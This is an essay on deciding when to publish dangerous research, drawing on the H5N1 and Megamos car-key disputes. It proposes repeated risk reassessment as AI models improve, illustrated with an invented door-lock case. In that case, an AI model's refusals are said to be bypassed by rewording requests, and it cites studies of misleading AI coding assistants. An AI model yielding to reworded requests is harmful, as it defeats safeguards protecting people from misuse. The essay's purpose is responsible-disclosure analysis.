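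The board then received new information. In February the World Health Organization brought specialists together to discuss unpublished data. The authors clarified what their viruses could do and revised both papers. The board also received unpublished evidence on how H5N1 was evolving in nature and a classified security briefing.

Meanwhile, the plan to share the missing details only with people who needed them had failed. *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) quotes board member Ken Berns as saying that there was no good international way to do it and that "no agency was willing to take it on". Without such a system, the board had to either publish the details or keep them from the health officials who might need them.

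The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. On Fouchier's, the board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The two sides had read the same paper and heard the same briefings:

| | Majority | Minority, on Fouchier's paper |
|---|---|---|
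| Could someone misuse it soon? | No. The mutations did not seem to make a virus that was both highly deadly and able to spread through the air | Yes. The virus seemed to spread through the air and to be as harmful as the original strain |
| Would it help public health? | Yes. It could help officials to spot dangerous strains and choose vaccines | Not soon. Natural viruses may evolve differently, and nobody could detect a dangerous one in time |

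The main disagreement was over whether Fouchier's virus was still as deadly once it could spread through the air. More experiments could have settled this, but they might have produced the knowledge that both sides feared. The board said that the final paper should not include further information that would let someone make a virus with both properties. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

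Both pieces of advice look reasonable given what the board knew at the time, but the second had two causes that are easy to confuse. The authors' clarifications gave the majority a reason to think the papers less dangerous. The failure to set up restricted access made withholding the details more harmful to public health, but did not make publishing them safer. If an agency had agreed to run a restricted-access system, the board might have kept to its first advice, at least for Fouchier's paper.

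The board's test also focused on near-term risk. It favoured open publication unless a finding posed a "significant and near-term risk", or a risk so serious that no benefit could justify it. But people who could not have used the papers in 2012 may be able to later. Nobody has publicly linked an attack to either paper, but this is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because biological attacks are so rare that 14 years without one would be likely anyway.

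Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who had served on the board, says in *H5N1* that two years after the papers appeared there was still no consensus on how to supervise such work.

### The car-key paper

Many car keys contain a chip that the car checks before it lets the engine start. In the autumn of 2012, Roel Verdult and Barış Ege of Radboud University and Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham found serious weaknesses in one such chip, Megamos Crypto. Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo used it. The researchers told the chip's manufacturer in November 2012, nine months before they planned to publish, and USENIX Security accepted their paper for August 2013.

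Another company, Volkswagen, learned of the paper on 23 May 2013 and asked the High Court in London to stop the researchers from publishing the chip's secret algorithm. The flaw had not become more dangerous by then. Satter (2013), in *Volkswagen stops academics from revealing car hack*, reports that Volkswagen said publication would help car thieves. The researchers called this overblown and pointed out that they had warned the manufacturer months earlier.

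On 25 June the judge, Colin Birss, temporarily banned the researchers from publishing the technical content. He accepted the importance of academic free speech, but said that "there is another high value, the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". He also thought that responsible researchers would have agreed to wait longer. They had already given more than the six months' notice common for hardware, but they gave it to the chip's maker, and Volkswagen did not find out until about six months later. Researchers who find a flaw in a component should therefore ask its maker early on which companies use it and whether the maker has told them.

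At the 2013 conference, Verdult gave a talk that left out the technical core of *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2013). The researchers also published a page under the paper's title with a cryptographic hash of the finished text, which recorded their priority without breaking the court's order.

The full paper appeared in August 2015, after the two sides had agreed on a change to the text. The conference's organisers wrote that the work "remains important and relevant" after two years (King and Henderson, 2015, *Message from the 22nd USENIX Security Symposium Program Chair*). The Dutch technology magazine Computable quotes an academic closely involved in the dispute, who could accept the change but regretted the time, money and effort lost. He said the experience did not encourage people to report flaws only to the manufacturer.

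The ban probably protected few car owners. The paper describes three attacks. Two exploited badly configured chips, and SOLV (2015), a Dutch law firm, quotes the researchers as saying they understood that measures had been taken against both. The third exploited the chip's design and affected every car that used it. Cars stay on the road for many years, so two years was not long enough to replace most of those chips.

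Thieves may also have already known how to bypass the chip. Verdult and colleagues say in the published paper that they began the study because police had told them about unexplained car thefts and suspected that the thieves had devices for bypassing it. The secret algorithm was not well hidden either, since it was contained in a product on sale for about €1,000. Meanwhile, newspaper readers around the world learned from coverage of the court case that the keys of expensive cars had a flaw.

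The paper also gives a simple remedy for one of the three attacks. Car owners with the right equipment could apply it themselves, but the ban delayed its publication by two years. One argument for the ban is that the paper would have saved less skilled thieves a lot of work, though nobody knows how many would have used it. But the researchers could have published the remedy and a general warning in 2013 and withheld the algorithm, which would have met most of Volkswagen's objection.

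### What the cases share, and which ones are missing

In all six cases, people outside the research team took part in the second judgement, as HAWK's designers and the lattice reviewers did in 2026. The outsiders often knew something that the authors didn't. Turner had not realized that his paper was about bombs, and the researchers who found the botulinum toxin did not know that existing antitoxins would work against it.

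The shortest disputes depended on a question of fact, such as whether a treatment existed or a company had changed its service. Once specialists had the answer, they could agree on what to publish. The H5N1 board split where the facts remained unclear. The car-key dispute lasted two years and was mostly about how much delay was fair, which no experiment can settle.

These cases offer little guidance on how quickly AI can change a finding's danger. Progress in AI was the main change in only one, the biology trial, where it weakened a reassuring result instead of making an attack easier. GPT-2 and Google's quantum circuits are closer to what authors now face, but in both the main change was that other people caught up.

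The sample is also biased, because findings that researchers quietly dropped leave no public record. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* asks why reviewers have identified so little worrying research in the life sciences, and treats H5N1 as an exception. Dangerous results may be rare, or researchers may abandon them before anyone else sees them.

Findings are more likely to be published if their danger has fallen than if it has risen, so danger appears to fall more often than it does. Suppose 20 groups each reassess a finding, and the danger has risen for ten and fallen for ten. If nine of the groups whose finding became safer publish, but only two of the others do, the danger fell in nine of the 11 published findings. A historian would conclude that waiting makes a finding safer about 80% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

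The bias also hides how well secrecy works. People can judge the decision to withhold Turner's paper because the journal released it after the war. If a group withheld a method in 2015 and nobody has rediscovered it, the decision may have been excellent, or it may have been a mistake because the method would have helped defenders and harmed nobody. Outsiders can't count it as either. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld weaknesses in cryptography in December 2026 but, unusually, said publicly that the weaknesses existed.

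Journals, funders and AI companies could reduce the bias without revealing any secrets. Each year, they could report how many findings they reassessed, and how many of those they published in full, cut, delayed or dropped.

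## A reassessment from completion to publication, step by step

In several of these cases, the second judgement happened only because someone outside the project raised a concern, as Szilard did about Turner's paper. Several proposals since 2018 would make such judgements a routine part of publishing AI research, although most describe a single decision.

### Earlier proposals

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues suggested that researchers in sensitive areas carry out a "pre-publication risk assessment". The researchers would ask what harm a particular capability could do if it became widely available, then decide whether to publish it and in how much detail. Brundage and colleagues offered this as a question for study and asked whether it was premature, since few critical systems used AI. They also imagined institutions that would hold a paper back until safeguards were ready while protecting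 its authors' claim to have been first. Their closest idea to repeated review was to have a trusted group study a dangerous result in private, then publish it if wider release seemed harmless.

*Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) includes a table of publication paths. Researchers can post a preprint at once, go through ordinary peer review, or have the risks assessed first. An assessment can lead to full publication, publication in stages, distribution to selected people, or no publication. Hagendorff would judge a finding by how much harm it could do and how soon, how easily people could obtain it, how much skill misuse would take, and whether anyone would notice it. He called forbidden knowledge "a dynamic concept" because what is too dangerous to share depends on time and place. However, his table includes only one assessment.

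He also saw that preprints let authors skip the assessment. He quotes a typical answer from mathematicians asked whether they would publish a fast way to break encryption: "I would publish it on arXiv immediately."

The most detailed proposal is Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), from a coalition of companies, universities and campaign groups. It makes six recommendations to three groups of people:

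- Researchers should report what their paper adds, its likely consequences and the computing it took, and should discuss the consequences with colleagues. The computing figure helps others estimate who could repeat the work.
- Research leaders should review the consequences early in a project and commend people who point out risks.
- Journals and conferences should have referees judge how thoroughly authors have considered the consequences, and have a separate panel of experts decide whether a paper is too risky to publish as it stands.

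The last two tasks are separate because authors would stop admitting risks if referees rejected papers over those risks.

Partnership on AI also warned that a "one-shot" evaluation could create a false sense of security, and wanted reflection to continue as the research developed. Its companion page, *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, suggests that authors could announce a date for reconsidering the release of withheld parts, much as Ovadya and Whittlestone proposed in 2019.

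### What researchers now do and support

Written risk assessments have become common. NeurIPS began asking for statements of wider impact in 2020, before the Partnership on AI's recommendations, and many papers now include a checklist. *ARA* (2026), a paper about using AI agents to check whether research is reproducible, includes a checklist with a question about safeguards for risky models and data, and answers in one sentence that its method and data carry no risk of misuse.

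*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) advises researchers who attack language software to notify the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication, decide separately whether to release their code, and explain their reasoning in the paper.

Some authors also check their findings again before they publish. *XOXO* (2025) describes a way to mislead AI coding assistants, including GitHub's Copilot. The researchers reported it to GitHub, later repeated the attack, and concluded that GitHub had fixed the problem. They did this on their own initiative. As the venue rules show, the main security conferences don't tell authors to reassess a paper when circumstances change.

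In a 2021 survey of machine-learning researchers, a strong majority thought that institutions should review work for potential harms before publishing it. But researchers may not want such a review to block papers. Hagendorff cites earlier polls in which most researchers opposed letting editors reject a paper because referees doubted that its findings were socially acceptable.

Newer data show concern about misuse but provide little evidence about review. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 survey responses from the summer of 2024. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, researchers most often named malicious use (10.6%). Only about 5% of those invited completed the survey. An earlier report on the same survey, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), found that researchers disagreed about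 their responsibilities. A researcher who worries about criminals using AI may still think the police are responsible for preventing it.

### The procedure

The procedure below combines these proposals with the practices described in earlier sections. Nobody has tested it as a whole. It is for papers whose authors can name a plausible misuse, so most papers would not need it.

The authors assess the finding before they submit the paper. They repeat the assessment before they post a preprint, hand in the final version, release the code or data, and give a talk. They also repeat it within a few days of any of these triggers:

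| Trigger | What to check | Usual effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A much stronger public model | Whether the model can carry out the attack with the paper, and without it | More caution, unless the model no longer needs the paper |
| An open-weight model of similar ability | Whether the decision relied on a company refusing dangerous requests | As above |
| A repair | Whether it works, and how many people have installed it | More openness as people install it |
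| A rival publication | Which details the rival has left out | More openness about everything the rival has published |
| A leak | Exactly what got out, and who has it | An immediate warning to defenders, then a decision about the rest |

One person should be responsible for watching for triggers. Otherwise each author may assume that somebody else is doing it.

At every point the authors answer four questions:

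1. Who can use the finding now? They repeat their estimate of users with the newest hosted and open-weight models.
2. Who can defend against it? They find out whether a repair exists, who has installed it, and what everyone else can do in the meantime.
3. What does secrecy still protect? They set aside anything that is already public or that a model can work out unaided. The waiting rule can help them compare the remaining harm with the cost of delay.
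4. What is the least restrictive release that is safe? They start from full publication and remove only the details that make a difference in their tests.

Starting from full publication matters because authors who start from secrecy have to justify everything they release, and may withhold harmless details that other researchers need.

The authors then write down the decision, its reasons and an expiry date, either the next planned release or 90 days away, whichever comes sooner. After that date they need a new decision to release anything more or to keep withholding anything. If they can't agree on one, the decision goes to someone outside the project whom they named at the start. Syed and Khan's proposal cancels approvals to publish when the evidence changes, but decisions to withhold need an end date too, because there may be nobody outside the group who knows there is anything to reconsider.

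The record should stay private until the sensitive details are out. Partnership on AI points out that a published list of possible misuses could give criminals a "roadmap". Its companion page suggests a log of accepted papers whose authors have delayed publication, which those authors could show to prospective employers. This would help a doctoral student who might otherwise apply for jobs without her best paper on her CV.

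### The lock paper from April to November

Suppose the door-lock group follows the calendar of ACM CCS 2026. It tells the lock maker about the flaw on 20 April and they agree on a 90-day deadline. About the locks themselves, assume that 100,000 are in use and that the maker can count how many have new software. In each test, an AI model tries to open a lock 30 times using the full manuscript and 30 times using only what is already public. Everything in the table is invented except the conference's deadlines and opening day.

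| Date in 2026 | Point or trigger | Locks without the repair | Successes with the manuscript | Successes without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | Submission | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | Publish everything 30 days after a repair |
| 13 July | Repair | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | Set 12 August as the date |
| 6 August | Stronger hosted model | 80,000 | 24 | 0 | **Withhold the radio commands and code** |
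| 12 August | Preprint | 77,000 | Not retested | Not retested | Post a version without them |
| 13 September | Final version | 55,000 | 24 | 0 | Keep withholding them |
| 5 October | Open-weight model | 42,000 | 3 | 0 | Keep withholding them |
| 26 October | Rival publication | 25,000 | 24 | 23 | **Publish everything, starting with the text** |
| 15 November | Code release | 12,000 | Not retested | Not retested | Release the code |
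| 17 November | Talk | 12,000 | Not retested | Not retested | Present the full method |

In April, only the few hundred specialists who could have found the flaw themselves can use the paper, so the group plans to publish everything, including its code, once landlords have had 30 days to install a repair. It still marks the code as private when it submits, because CCS doesn't let authors change their files during review. The lock maker releases the repair on day 84, and the group confirms that the attack no longer opens an updated lock.

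The new AI model comes out six days before the planned release. It refuses some of the group's requests, but rewording them is enough to get past the refusals. With the manuscript, it opens a lock in 24 of 30 attempts. Four fifths of the locks still lack the repair, so the group changes its plan and writes a new record:

- Decision: on 12 August, publish the description of the flaw and the instructions for updating. Withhold the radio commands and the code.
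- Reasons: the new model can open a lock with the full manuscript but not without it, and 80,000 locks are still vulnerable.
- Expiry: 13 September, or earlier if there is another trigger.

Before posting the shorter version, the group checks that it is safe. With the commands removed, the model fails in all 30 attempts. After *n* failures in a row, however, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 10% here, and a burglar who kept trying would soon get in at that rate. Before handing in the final version, the group therefore makes another 300 attempts, which take about 100 hours at 20 minutes each. All of them fail, so the rate is probably below 1%. The conference's chairs agree to publish the paper without the commands.

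The open-weight model that comes out in October is much worse at the chip work, succeeding in three of 30 attempts. But a burglar can keep running it until an attempt works, and no company can stop them. This gives the group another reason to keep the commands private.

On 26 October, a rival group publishes a paper that contains the same commands. The August model now opens a lock in 23 of 30 attempts without the first group's manuscript. The 25,000 unrepaired locks are in danger, but the first group can no longer protect them by withholding its manuscript. The group's fuller explanation could help other lock makers check their own products, so the group posts the whole text two days later and asks the maker to send landlords an urgent reminder.

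The group holds back the code a little longer because a finished program would help burglars who have no AI model. By 15 November, strangers have posted several working programs based on the rival's paper, so the group releases its own. Before the talk, the speaker decides not to answer questions about a second brand of lock, whose maker is still working on a fix.

If the group had judged the risk only in April, it would have published the commands on 12 August, when 77,000 locks were vulnerable and anyone could pay for a model that could use them. If it had stopped reassessing after 6 August, it would still be withholding commands that anyone could read in the rival's paper.

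Real results will often be less clear. If the model succeeded in 12 attempts with the manuscript and 6 without it, the authors could reasonably disagree about what to do. They should then choose the narrower release and set an early expiry date.

### A reassuring safety evaluation

The second group's paper is also due in final form on 13 September, so the same dates matter to it. In January the group tested the leading AI models and wrote that lock makers had time. Suppose it tried each of five models 30 times on the chip work, and every attempt failed.

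When the August model comes out, repeating the test on it takes about ten hours. If the model succeeds in 24 of 30 attempts, the group has to change its conclusion and should correct any preprint the same day.

If the group can't repeat the test, it should put a dated warning in the abstract, such as "No model we tested in January 2026 could do this work. We have not tested later models." A warning on page 12 would help much less, because many readers won't get that far.

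The result needs an expiry date even if no new model appears. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), people often discover a system's unexpected capabilities only after its release. A model that failed in January might succeed in June because somebody has found a better way to instruct it.

A new test can also make a reassuring paper dangerous. If the group finds instructions that get the August model to do the chip work, a burglar could use them too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities may be sensitive to share. The group should publish the new success rate promptly, but apply the four questions to the instructions before deciding whether to release them.

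### Objections

Repeated review takes time that small groups may not have. In the example, the lock group runs AI tests at six of its nine checks. If each round of tests took two days, the total would be 12 working days, which a company could spare more easily than two doctoral students could. Partnership on AI worries that extensive reviews would disadvantage smaller organisations and that researchers would avoid an overly cumbersome process. It suggests letting low-risk work through quickly and giving researchers access to a shared pool of experts.

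Those measures would help, and a check might take only an hour if nothing has changed. But they don't cover the cost of the tests a dangerous finding needs. Funders or conferences could pay for these tests, since the public gets most of the benefit. A group without that funding could at least run one overnight test before each release it can't undo.

Claiming a result is dangerous can also be good publicity. Hagendorff notes that researchers may withhold results, or show them only to chosen colleagues and journalists, as a marketing strategy. Critics suspected OpenAI of this when it held back GPT-2. Partnership on AI adds that a company might present an overly restrictive policy as responsible when its real aim is to protect intellectual property.

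An expiry date makes this harder to sustain, because the company would need new reasons every few months. Authors should also avoid announcing that they are withholding something unless defenders need to know. Once the details are out, they can publish the record so that others can repeat the tests. None of this would stop a company that kept its records secret forever, so someone outside it needs to see them.

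Another objection is that authors are poor judges of their own work because they want to publish. Hagendorff expects some to play down the risks in order to do so. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can manipulate the answers of AI search tools, shows the difficulty. It gives three reasons for publishing: companies already sell such manipulation, the measurements will probably help defenders more than manipulators, and secrecy would leave others unable to judge the problem. It also leaves out the templates that would make manipulation easier. These arguments are sensible, but the people making them gain a publication if readers accept them.

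The procedure reduces this problem if an outsider checks each decision to release something that the authors can't take back. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a system that goes further, in which high-risk organisations and researchers would have to submit their results to official authorities before publication. That system is meant to enforce limits on AI research, a much larger aim than checking individual papers. Officials would not have the authors' interest in publishing, but they might delay harmless work because people would blame them for a disaster but seldom for a late paper.

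Withholding details also makes research harder to check. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) keeps some material private while software makers deal with the flaws, and acknowledges that this limits others' ability to rerun the work. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* argues that missing code hurts defenders most, because attackers will always find the time to rebuild an attack and defenders often can't. The paper advises authors who think their code is too dangerous to release to ask whether they should publish the attack at all.

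That argument is strongest when the code stays private indefinitely. The lock group withheld its code for about three months after the preprint, and could have let an independent laboratory test the attack in confidence during that time. If authors print the date of their next decision in the paper, other researchers can at least plan to check the result, which they can't do if the paper lists the code only as "available on request".
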